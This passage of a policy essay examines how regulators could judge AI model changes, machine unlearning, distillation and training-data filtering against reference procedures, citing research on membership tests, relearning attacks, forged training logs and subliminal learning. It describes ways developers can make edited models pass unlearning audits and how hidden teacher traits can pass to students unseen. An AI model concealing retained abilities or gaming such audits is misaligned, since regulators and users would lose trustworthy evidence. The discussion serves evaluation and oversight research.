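This arithmetic is close to a worst case, and it shows only that the rule wouldn't stop a decline if one began. Many new devices are better than their predicates, and companies have commercial reasons to improve them. The recall studies don't measure gradual decline, because a device can inherit a fault from its immediate predicate without one.

### Three remedies

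Regulators could compare each new product with the original. The FDA already does something similar when a company keeps modifying its own product. The company can make minor changes without a new submission, but under FDA guidance it has to compare each new version with the last one the agency cleared, so that small changes can't pile up unnoticed. Changes can still pile up from one clearance to the next, because each clearance sets a new starting point. The original version of old hardware may no longer exist, or may be so outdated that matching it would be no achievement. A fixed performance standard avoids both problems, and since 2019 the FDA has let makers of some well-understood devices meet one instead of comparing their device directly with a predicate.

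**Regulators could bar recalled predicates.** The law rules out a predicate only if the FDA took it off the market or a court found that it broke certain rules. Most recalls are voluntary, so they don't rule out a predicate. A ban would be simple to enforce, but it might not prevent many recalls. Only 0.8% of the devices in the study by Everhart's group, or about 280, had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. If the predicates caused the whole 9.3-point difference, avoiding them would have prevented about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. A ban aimed at Class I recalls might do more good, because the other JAMA study found a much stronger association. Any ban should exempt a new device that fixes the fault that led to the predicate's recall.

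In 2018 the FDA considered publishing the names of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push companies towards newer ones. It dropped the focus on age after public comments. An old implant may have years of safety data, while newer software is more likely to have modern security. Everhart's group found that devices were slightly less likely to have a recall when their newest predicate was older, which also counts against a simple age limit. It makes more sense for a clearance to expire if the company never supplies the missing evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggests this for AI devices, because their recalls tended to come soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation.

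### The FDA's unfinished guidance

The FDA's 2023 draft takes a milder approach than any of these. It recommends that companies choose a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- hasn't caused more injuries or malfunctions than expected;
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use;
- has never had a design-related recall.

These are recommendations, which companies should follow "whenever possible". In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to sell a device that measures bone with sound waves, and the only valid predicate has had a design-related recall. The company can still use that predicate, but should say so publicly and describe the tests that show it has dealt with the fault. This compromise is sensible because a strict ban would leave the company with no predicate. But the draft wouldn't stop drift, because a company could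 follow all four recommendations at every step and still end up with the 40% decline.

The draft has made little visible progress. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places it on neither of the two priority lists, but on a third list headed "Under Construction". That list is for documents the agency means to develop as resources permit, according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development*. In March 2026 the FDA's website still marked the draft "Not for implementation". The fiscal 2027 priorities described in Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* are mainly about AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

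The agency aims to finalise, withdraw, revise or reopen 80% of its drafts within three years after comments close, and all of them within five. Comments on this draft closed in early December 2023, so those periods end in December 2026 and December 2028.

### When an AI developer says its new model is like the last one

Suppose a developer puts one language model through a full safety assessment. Four models later, it asks for lighter testing because the newest one scores about the same as its immediate predecessor. The EU's code of practice allows a version of this for models that are "similarly safe or safer". The FDA's experience suggests what a regulator should require to match:

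| What must match | What the developer should show | A difference that should rule out lighter testing |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Similar users, tasks, tools and freedom to act without approval | The earlier model only answered questions, and the new one can run code and send emails |
| Design and training | A list of changes, with a reason to think that each leaves the risk no higher | The developer added a large amount of specialised biology data |
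| Dangerous abilities | Results for both models on the same up-to-date tests, within a margin fixed beforehand | The new model completes a dangerous task that the old one never could |
| Safeguards | Both models' resistance to the same attacks, including recently invented ones | The old model had an output filter that the new one lacks |
| Safety record | Incidents involving the earlier model, and what the developer did about them | An unresolved failure has a cause that the two models share |

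Use comes first because the same model can be much more dangerous in a different setting, as happened with mesh. Even if a developer changes only the software around the model, the change raises questions that the old assessment never covered if the new software lets the model act on other computers.

A developer should have to show all these similarities to the same earlier model. If it matched one model's abilities and another's safeguards, those safeguards might have been adequate only for a weaker model. The FDA similarly doesn't let a company claim the same intended use as one predicate and the same technology as another that has a different use.

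Similar scores can also mislead. If both models score zero on a test of designing a pathogen, the test may be too hard to show that the new model is much closer to succeeding. The regulator should ask for tests of easier tasks, or of the separate steps of the hard one, until the results distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one.

With AI models, drift is more likely to make a product too capable than to make it worse, because developers are trying to increase ability. If each model may be 5% better than the last at some dangerous task, the tenth successor can be 63% better than the original. The regulator should therefore compare every new model with the one that had the full assessment, and also set a fixed ceiling. This comparison is easier for an AI model than for an implant from the 1990s, since a developer can keep an exact copy of the first model and run it again. The developer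 should rerun the old model on current tests instead of relying on its old scores, because testers may since have found better ways to draw out what a model can do.

A safety record is harder to establish for a language model. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of a spinal implant can choose between two sound predicates, one on the market for 3 years and the other for 15, and picks the older one for its longer history of safe use. Developers often replace a language model within months, so its successor may have to rely on a predicate whose problems users haven't had time to find.

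## Judging approximate unlearning against retraining

When a developer edits a model to forget something, the new version should resemble the old one in almost every other respect, so a regulator cannot use that resemblance to judge whether the forgetting worked. The useful comparison is with a model trained without the data, but probably nobody has trained one for the largest models.

### What the definition promises

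Retraining without the hospital's letters could produce any of many models, and exact unlearning gives each of them the same probability as retraining would. Approximate unlearning may depart from those probabilities, and two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), limit how far. In the definition that Marino and colleagues use, which comes from research on data privacy, every set of possible models B must satisfy

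P(unlearned model is in B) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(retrained model is in B) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

Suppose an observer examines a model to tell whether a particular letter was ever in its training data, using a method that wrongly flags 1% of letters that were never there. At ε = 1, with a negligible δ, the method can correctly flag at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the letters that the developer removed. That limit rises to 20% at ε = 3 and to over 99% at ε = 5, where the guarantee gives very little protection.

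δ is an allowance for outright failure. A procedure that left the letters completely intact one time in a hundred could still meet the definition with δ = 0.01, so a regulator should insist on a much smaller figure.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that the model still works. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a version that allows comparison with any suitable reference algorithm, not just the developer's usual training. Under that definition, replacing the model with random numbers would count as perfect unlearning, because random numbers don't depend on the letters. A regulator who receives a certificate should ask what the proof compares the model with, and how well the model performs after unlearning.

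### Methods with a proof, and their scale

Developers can reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by preparing for it before training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called SISA, in which the developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. To remove a letter, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, this takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

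The saving shrinks quickly as the number of requests grows. Ten letters scattered at random over 20 shards would fall in about eight of them. Removing the hospital's letters would take little retraining only if the developer had put them all in one shard before anyone complained. Each model also learns from less data, which tends to make the combination less accurate. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can't add this structure to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

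*Certified removal* edits a finished model and proves a limit on ε and δ. It works best for simple models, such as logistic regression, in which the training error forms a bowl with a single lowest point (mathematicians call this convex). The developer:

1. calculates how strongly the unwanted record pulled on the parameters;
2. uses the curvature of the bowl to estimate where the lowest point would be without that record;
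3. moves the parameters there;
4. adds enough random noise to hide the error that remains.

The proof depends on the error surface being shaped like a bowl, with a single low point. A neural network's error surface has many low points, so the estimate in step 2 can be badly wrong.

Researchers have extended certified methods to neural networks, but only small ones. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers up to ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. The performance gap between its method and retraining grew from 1.4 points on the smallest network to 4.1 on the largest. A certified method from 2020 has no result on the two larger networks. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) concludes that certified guarantees "do not transfer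 to full-parameter language models".

### Edits to large models

Developers of large language models have to rely on edits that come with no proof that they work. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes the main ones. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the parameters to make the unwanted text less likely. Unconstrained, it can make the whole model collapse.

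Later methods try to limit the damage. GradDiff also trains the model on text worth keeping. NPO treats the unwanted text as a bad answer and penalises it more gently. Other methods teach the model to reply that it doesn't know, and RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the topic towards random values. All of these can make the hospital's letters harder to extract, but none guarantees a limit on how much of them remains, so the case for accepting any of these methods rests entirely on tests.

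### Comparison with a retrained model

Retraining is practical for small models, so researchers can compare approximate unlearning with it directly. They often use TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They train a model on the full collection, use an approximate method to remove some authors, and compare the result with a model trained only on the others.

How closely approximate unlearning matches retraining depends on the measure used. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, made 234 unlearned versions of models that handle both images and text. Of the versions that still worked well, 78% were closer than the original model to the retrained model's test scores, but 94% were farther from its internal activity. In one part of the study, the unlearned models could still answer 25% of the forgotten questions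 after the researchers reordered the answer options, compared with 6% for the model trained without those questions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also found that edits which looked successful from the outputs often left the model's internals unlike those of a retrained model.

These internal differences count against the edit if the law requires an equivalent result. If the law requires equivalent protection, they matter only if someone could exploit them. Exploitation is a realistic worry when the developer has published the model's parameters or lets customers train it further, and a smaller one when outsiders can only send the model questions.

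Some researchers are trying to evaluate unlearning without a retrained model. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes one such test. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* offers a way to screen edits, but the screen returns no result when its assumptions fail, and the paper doesn't present it as proof of deletion.

### Membership tests

A *membership test* estimates whether a record was in the training data. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, so the tester compares the probability the model assigns to a patient's letter with those it assigns to similar letters it never saw. After good unlearning, the removed letter's probability should be similar to the others. An unusually low probability would reveal that the letter had been removed.

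Early tests of this kind were too easy to pass. In a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS conference, entrants tried to make a model that estimated ages from photographs forget some of the faces. In 2024 Hayes and colleagues showed that common membership tests, which apply one cut-off to every record, had overstated the privacy of unlearning compared with tests adjusted to each record.

Membership tests can also miss real deletions, which makes them poor evidence when a deletion is in doubt. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models, leaving out one chosen record at a time. Many of these deletions went undetected, even though the record was certainly absent. For 7.8% of the records in one comparison, the test detected the deletion only when the researchers gave it access to more of the model's internal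 activity.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose an auditor wants one set of measurements to confirm *n* different deletions. Each deletion has its own score, a weighted sum of the measurements, which should respond strongly to that deletion and at most a fraction ρ as strongly to any other. Luo and colleagues prove that the auditor needs at least

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ²)

independent measurements. For 1,000 patients and ρ = 0.1, that is 91. A report with three or four summary figures can't come close to checking each patient's deletion separately.

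Luo and colleagues also show how a partial removal can pass a test. If a patient had two letters and the developer removed only one, the test may give nearly the same score as if both had been removed. Auditors won't notice this if they have only tried the test on deletions of unrelated records, so they should also try it on partial removals.

Finally, the researchers built a very simple task with coloured shapes, in which a good method should remove any colour and shape pair on request. Of the 20 baselines they tried, only retraining handled every pair. A developer that shows its edit works on one set of letters hasn't shown that it will work on the next set.

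### Planted records

An auditor can get firmer evidence by planting artificial records, such as invented letters, before training. The auditor writes the letters and chooses at random which ones go into the training data. The developer trains the model, removes the planted letters from it, and gives it to the auditor. If the auditor can guess better than chance which letters were in the training data, the removal was incomplete. The letters the auditor kept out show how the model responds to text it wasn't trained on, so the auditor doesn't need a retrained model for comparison.

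Sarmasarkar and colleagues turned this idea into a test of ε, using ordinary training data instead of invented records. They repeatedly trained and unlearned models with a random half of the candidate records, guessed which half they had used, and calculated the smallest ε consistent with the accuracy of their guesses. Two certified methods gave values near zero at ordinary privacy settings. Edits without a valid proof often gave values in the tens, and the highest was at least 142.5, for an image-classification network.

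That highest value belonged to a method with a certificate, but the certificate's proof assumes a bowl-shaped error surface, which the network didn't have. The value also concerns thousands of images together. By the paper's formula, guessing correctly for roughly 70% of 3,000 images is enough to reach it, so it doesn't mean that the auditors could identify any single image with near certainty.

A good score in this audit is much weaker evidence than a bad one. One certified method scored about zero even when the researchers set ε to 100,000, a value so large that the method's guarantee is meaningless. Either the method works far better than its proof requires or the audit is too weak to detect the fault. Results also don't carry over between tasks. Gradient ascent followed by ordinary training scored 0.17 on a small model of Shakespeare's text and at least 79.5 on images.

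Researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can cheat some schemes that use planted records, so the auditor should keep the planted records indistinguishable from real ones and request their removal in the usual way. The auditor also has to plant the records before training starts, so this method doesn't work for models already in use.

### Does the material come back?

Another test is to train the edited model a little more and see whether it recovers what it lost, which it often does. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which RMU reduced a model's score on questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Further training on just five examples of other material raised it back to 62.4%.

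Newer results are similar. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model regained 27 percentage points when edited with RMU and 30 with a variant. Some edited models regained less, but mostly because the edit had also badly damaged their general abilities. The edit in *BLADE* (2026) scored very well on TOFU but did worse after further training. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) withstood further training better than several common edits but not as well as retraining.

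*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that further training can undo most unlearning edits because they change the few dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, which are easily restored, and leave the many minor ones almost untouched.

Feng and colleagues warn that this test can also make an edit look worse than it is, because further training may teach the model the answers. They trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model was released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known about them. It improved on questions about the other authors, presumably because the questions shared patterns that revealed answers. Optimised prompts can cause the same problem. One contained enough information to raise an unedited model's score on the biology questions from 39.9% to 53.8%.

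The remedy is to give the same further training to a model that never had the material. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them the material, but if the edited model improves much faster, it had retained some of it. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *OpenUnlearning* and found that many edited models regained the material faster than a retrained one.

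### How reliable are the tests?

Dorna and colleagues also devised a way to evaluate the tests themselves. They trained 30 models on the material to be forgotten, in varied forms, and 30 similar models without it. A good test should rank the models trained on the material above those that weren't. Lee and colleagues evaluated 20 tests this way, then applied them to 150 models edited with eight methods. The table gives some of their results. A score of 0.5 in the third column is no better than guessing. The last column shows how closely the models that passed each test matched a retrained model in their response to further training, with 1 for a perfect match.

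| Test | What it measures | Share of pairs ranked correctly | Match with retraining after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the removed answers | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Truth Ratio | Preference for true answers over false ones | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Membership test (loss) | How probable the model finds the text | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Extraction Strength | How much of a text the model needs before it completes the rest | 0.89 | 0.77 |
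| CKA | Overall similarity of internal activity | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | Whether the original model can recover the answer from the edited model's internal activity | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Word overlap is easy to explain to a court but does badly on both measures. Truth Ratio is nearly the best at telling the two groups of models apart, but models that passed it often changed quite differently from a retrained model once training resumed. A regulator who looked only at the third column would therefore choose the wrong test.

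Lee and colleagues designed the first metric, the Unlearning Depth Score. They copy internal activity from a retrained model into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how much the log-probability of the removed answer falls. They then repeat this with activity from the edited model. If the log-probability falls by 2 with the retrained model's activity and by only 0.5 with the edited model's, the score for that layer is 0.5/2, or 0.25, meaning that three quarters of the knowledge is still recoverable there.

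The score looks promising, but it needs a retrained model as its baseline, so an authority could normally ask for it only on a small copy of the developer's system. The 150 edited models were also small, with about a billion parameters each.

Developers can also train a model to pass a test. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) judged eleven edits on forgetting, retained ability, resistance to leaks, and whether the developer could show the user evidence of deletion. None met all four criteria. They then added a training step that directly increased the quantity they used as evidence, and scores rose sharply for three methods that had lacked such evidence.

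That is a reasonable engineering goal, but a measurement is much less useful to an auditor once the developer has trained the model to produce it. The full system Tiwary and colleagues propose also uses the original model to write drafts and rejects those the measurement flags. In the hospital's case, this would put a filter in front of a model that still contains the patients' letters.

### Where retraining falls short as a reference

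Before retraining, somebody has to decide what data to leave out, and that can be hard. A patient's letter may also appear in a colleague's email or in a court document, and any copy the search misses will remain in the training data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures with that person in the background.

Chance variation in training causes a different problem. Suppose an authority measures how often each of five retrained models reveals a diagnosis, and accepts an edited model only if its rate falls within their range. Even a sixth retrained model would fall outside that range one time in three. It takes 39 retrained models to reduce this to one in twenty. Nobody will pay to retrain a large model that many times, so the authority should estimate the variation from smaller models and allow for it when setting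 its margin.

Retraining also leaves the model able to guess at what the developer removed. A patient who objects only to the unauthorized use of her letter may not mind guesses based on other people's lawfully used data. But if she fears exposure, the developer may need a filter as well as retraining.

### Why the final model can't prove what went into it

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can prove unlearning from a model's parameters alone. Each training step averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples, and two different batches can produce almost the same average. For every step that used a patient's letter, a developer could in principle find another batch, without the letter, that leads to nearly the same parameters. The finished model could therefore have been trained either with the letter or without it.

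The researchers tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 examples, the replacement steps produced parameters within a distance of about one millionth of the originals. The researchers concluded that a developer can claim only that it followed a particular procedure, and that it must let outsiders check this claim.

Later work suggests such a forgery is harder. An auditor who repeats a training step on different hardware gets a very slightly different result because of rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences and found that existing forgeries left errors often several orders of magnitude larger, which a careful auditor would notice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, data suitable for a forgery are vanishingly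 rare unless someone engineers them. Neither result rules out a better forgery, but for now a detailed training log is much stronger evidence than Thudi and colleagues feared.

Such a log would contain saved copies of the model, the data in each batch and the settings for each step. An auditor could repeat a random selection of steps and compare the results. This check is much better at detecting the use of a large dataset than of a single letter. If 1% of the training documents came from a forbidden dataset and each batch held 1,000 documents, nearly every step would have used some of it, so a developer hiding this would have to forge nearly every step. A letter used once would appear in only one step, and an auditor who repeated 100 steps out of a million would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking that step.

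A log also shows, at most, that the developer carried out the procedure. That is valuable for sharding, certified removal or a restart from an earlier copy, because there is independent reason to think these procedures work. For gradient ascent or RMU, it shows only that the developer edited the model, and the effect of the edit remains unknown.

### Does unlearning serve the law's purpose?

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the enthusiasm for unlearning comes from confusing *removal*, which eliminates the influence of particular training data, with *suppression*, which stops a model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other, and they argue that most methods described as unlearning for large models are suppression. Neither controls what people do with an innocent-looking answer, and either can unintentionally damage a model's other abilities.

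The two aims can also conflict. A filter may need to keep a record of a patient's details to block them, even if the patient asked the developer to delete them. Bogen and colleagues don't reject unlearning, but they want policymakers to treat it as an imperfect best effort and judge it against a specific goal.

Marino and colleagues reply that the field should fix the problem rather than abandon unlearning. They would limit the word "unlearning" to methods that change a model's parameters, discuss filters separately, and have researchers and legislators work together on the remaining gaps. The narrower definition would help a regulator because developers could no longer call a filter unlearning. But it wouldn't settle how much an edit removes, since gradient ascent and RMU also change parameters and would still meet the definition.

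The criticism is convincing against unlearning as a general way to control what models do. It is weaker when someone wants a known set of records removed for a stated reason. In that case the regulator can define success, even if the available tests measure it poorly.

### Evidence for one person's erasure request

Suppose one of the hospital's patients asks for erasure, and the authority has decided that the developer may comply by making her letter practically impossible to extract. It should ask for:

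1. **A record of the search.** The developer should list the copies it found, including quotations in other documents, and explain how it looked for them.
2. **Extraction attempts on both models.** The same prompts should recover the letter, or comparable ones, from the original model and fail on the edited one. The developer should report this patient's result separately from any average.
3. **Planted letters.** If the developer removes 300 of them and testers can't recover any, the true rate of recovery for such letters is probably below 1%. They have to be as easy for the model to memorise as the real letter, or the result will be too flattering.
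4. **Further training.** After some training on unrelated text, the removed planted letters should be no easier to recover than planted letters that the model never had.
5. **A check on general ability.** An edit that ruins the model will pass every test of forgetting.

Models already in use contain no planted letters. The developer can add some to a copy of the model through further training and then remove them, but a model may store recently learned text differently from text learned early in training. The authority should therefore give this evidence less weight and rely more on extraction attempts by independent testers.

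Passing all five tests supports the claim that people with the testers' skill and access couldn't extract the letter, which may be enough for a patient who fears exposure. It doesn't prove that the letter's influence has gone. If the developer has published the parameters, attackers will have more access and unlimited time, so the fourth test should be much more demanding.

### Evidence for an unlawfully obtained dataset

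Now suppose the hospital never had the right to share its letters, and the developer used all of them to improve its model's medical skill. If the authority wants only to protect the patients, it can apply the same tests to every patient's letters, with more planted records and a limit for each person. If the authority wants the developer to give up what it gained, as the FTC's orders required, those tests don't address the question, because none of them can show how much of the model's medical skill came from the letters.

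In that case the authority should insist on exact unlearning. The developer could retrain from scratch, retrain the affected shards, or restart from a copy saved before it first used the letters. The developer should hand over the list of training data, the log and the saved copies, and an independent auditor should search the data for the letters and repeat a random sample of steps. The cost is also easier to justify because one training run covers thousands of patients. An approximate edit can still reduce the risk of exposure while the new model is in training, but the authority shouldn't count it as compliance.

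## Judging distillation against retraining on filtered data

Sometimes a model has a dangerous ability that doesn't come from any particular training record. For example, a developer might discover that its model gives useful help with making a pathogen, which it could have learned from thousands of textbooks, papers and forum posts. In this case, the reference procedure is to retrain the model on filtered data. The substitute is to suppress the ability in a teacher model and then distill that teacher into a student.

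A regulator will normally want equivalent protection here, because nobody needs a chemistry textbook's influence removed for its own sake, as a patient might with her letter. Resemblance to a model retrained on filtered data is still useful evidence, since a model that never learned something is a good comparison for one that has supposedly lost it.

### Why suppression may leave the ability in place

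Models edited to remove an ability often regain it after a little further training, probably because the edit blocks the ability but leaves most of what produces it intact.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with a better edit than any developer could make in practice. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and a second, the filtered reference, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When both models were trained further on Korean text, the bilingual one improved much faster. A third model, trained from random parameters to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference.

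Before the extra training, all three models behaved almost identically, so ordinary questions couldn't have revealed which one still had the ability. A developer therefore can't establish that the ability is gone just by showing that its edited model answers like a filtered one.

The third model did well because it had no suppressed ability to recover. A student that starts from random parameters learns only from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs are useless on a dangerous topic, imitating them doesn't train the student to develop the ability, even if the teacher still has it.

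### Suppress, randomise, distil

In practice the developer has no filtered model to copy, so it has to make do with an edited one. Lee and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The developer suppresses the ability with an ordinary edit. The researchers mostly used MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all possible next tokens when the text is on the unwanted topic, while keeping its normal performance elsewhere.
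2. It makes a damaged copy of the edited model to serve as the student. Each parameter becomes (1 − α) × its edited value + α × β × a random number. At α = 0.6, for example, every parameter shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise goes in. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from scratch.
3. It trains the student on ordinary text to match the probabilities that the teacher gives for each next token. The researchers stopped once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities they wanted to keep, or after one pass through the training data.

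The text in step 3 doesn't need sorting. In the language experiment, half of this text was Korean. The teacher predicted the English passages well and guessed almost at random on the Korean ones, and the student learned to do the same. The developer needs labelled examples only for step 1, which made up less than 0.01% of the training data.

This convenience creates a legal problem because the student still processes the unwanted text. A developer ordered to stop using certain data couldn't comply this way unless it first removed that data from the distillation text.

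### How close the students came to the reference

| Experiment | Parameters | Ability to keep | Ability to remove | Comparison with a filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 million | English | Korean | About as resistant to further training at the strongest setting |
| Arithmetic | 300 million | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division | About as resistant at the strongest setting |
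| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 2 billion | General knowledge | Biological and cyber-security knowledge | None, only comparisons with other edits |

In the first two experiments, the researchers trained the models for another 500 steps at ten different learning rates and recorded the best result an attacker could have got. This test is fair because a real attacker would also keep the best attempt.

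The result depends on the teacher. In arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher got 80% of additions and subtractions right and about 1% of multiplications and divisions. The RMU teacher got 62% and 7%, and its students were less resistant to further training. Even the MaxEnt teacher had lost about 8 points on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and a student trained to imitate it will tend to inherit that loss.

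The hazardous knowledge experiment is the most realistic and the least encouraging. Distillation made both edits more resistant, but two rival methods, SAM and RepNoise, offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. On the language and arithmetic tasks, both had held up much less well. The student's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25. At α = 0.6, the setting the researchers had used in their main comparison on the smaller models, it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

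Lee and colleagues blame too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what the original model was trained on, whereas the smaller students at α = 0.6 needed 20–35% of their original training text. Their explanation is plausible, and a large developer could afford far more training. But the hazardous knowledge may also be harder to separate, because dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology, while Korean and English look different on the page.

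### What distillation saves

At its strongest setting, the method needed 60–80% as much computation as retraining on filtered data. On a run as expensive as Grok 4's, that would save roughly $100–200 million.

The real saving in computation may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps. Each step of distillation also requires running the teacher, which adds about a third to the step's computation when teacher and student are the same size. With the teacher included, distillation takes between 80% and 107% of the computation needed for retraining. Weaker settings take much less computation, but they also give less resistance.

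Distillation makes more financial sense for a developer that was going to distil anyway. Companies often train a smaller student to make a model cheaper to run, and suppressing the ability in the teacher first adds little to the cost. The developer also saves the cost of searching its entire training data for dangerous material, which Lee and colleagues describe as often infeasible. But evidence published two months later suggests that this search can be quite cheap.

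### How well filtered retraining works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. They could then discard every flagged document, or use a small classifier to pick out the harmless ones to keep. Filtering with both the list and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

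Gray and Smith's experts doubted that anyone could find every passage of every book. This filter avoids that problem by targeting a topic and discarding a lot of harmless text. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. The filter might harm a medical model more, since discarding one document in twelve for mentioning things like pathogens must remove a good deal of useful biology.

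The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version of the test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best edits could. Further training on unrelated text left them unchanged, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, one of the strongest edits available. Lee and colleagues used at most about 8 million tokens of further training, on much smaller models, so we can't assume that their students would withstand as much.

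O'Brien and colleagues qualify the value of this resistance, since someone who can run 100 steps of further training can probably run 10,000. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training material, and mention that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much that difficulty would slow a determined group.

Filtering also has a weakness that more training data can't fix. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well, because it could still read and use facts it lacked. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defence alone, but no defence held up when the model was both trained further and given the text. This weakness matters less if the text is easy to find, because an attacker who can find it can also read it without the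 model's help. It could matter more for a model that reads many papers and works out how to combine them, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

A second limit is that filtering may not work for everything a developer wants to remove. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. A regulator should therefore limit its acceptance to the kind of ability the developer tested.

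If the developer is about to train a new model anyway, filtering the data adds almost no expense, and regulators have little reason to accept distillation instead. The case for distillation is stronger when the next full training run is far off.

### When the removed data made little difference

Hacking ability is harder to filter out. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed cyberattack material from the model's training because it planned to let anyone download the parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

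The new training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the cyberattack material prevented less than 10 points of that gain. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still exploit about four flaws out of five.

There are two likely explanations. One is that the removal came too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and the company made its cuts in the later stages, so K3's original training may already have supplied much of what the model needed. The other is that writing an exploit mostly requires general programming skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed security-related text and exercises but kept the general coding tasks, and the new model's main purpose was to improve at those tasks.

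If the first explanation is right, filtering from the beginning would work much better. If the second is right, even the reference procedure would fail, and a student that matched it perfectly would still be able to hack. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. Training small models from scratch with and without the security material would help to do so, provided the models were large enough to write exploits.

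Moonshot may well have met its own standard. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test, a rival downloadable model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. The released Kimi model did not beat that score, though it would have without the curbs. But this standard compares a model with whatever is already available, much as a medical device is compared with its predicate, so the permitted level rises every time somebody releases a stronger model. A regulator that wants the ability removed has to say so and set a fixed ceiling.

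### Can a student inherit what its teacher hides?

The main objection to distillation is that a student can learn things from its teacher that appear nowhere in its training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Subliminal Learning*. In their basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

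Nobody reading those numbers would have found any reference to cats. If a dangerous tendency can pass from teacher to student in the same way, a developer can't make distillation safe just by inspecting the text that passes between them.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and generally didn't find it when the base models were different. Their mathematical explanation is that if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, then, under simplifying assumptions, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any text also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. The step doesn't have this tendency when the starting parameters are different.

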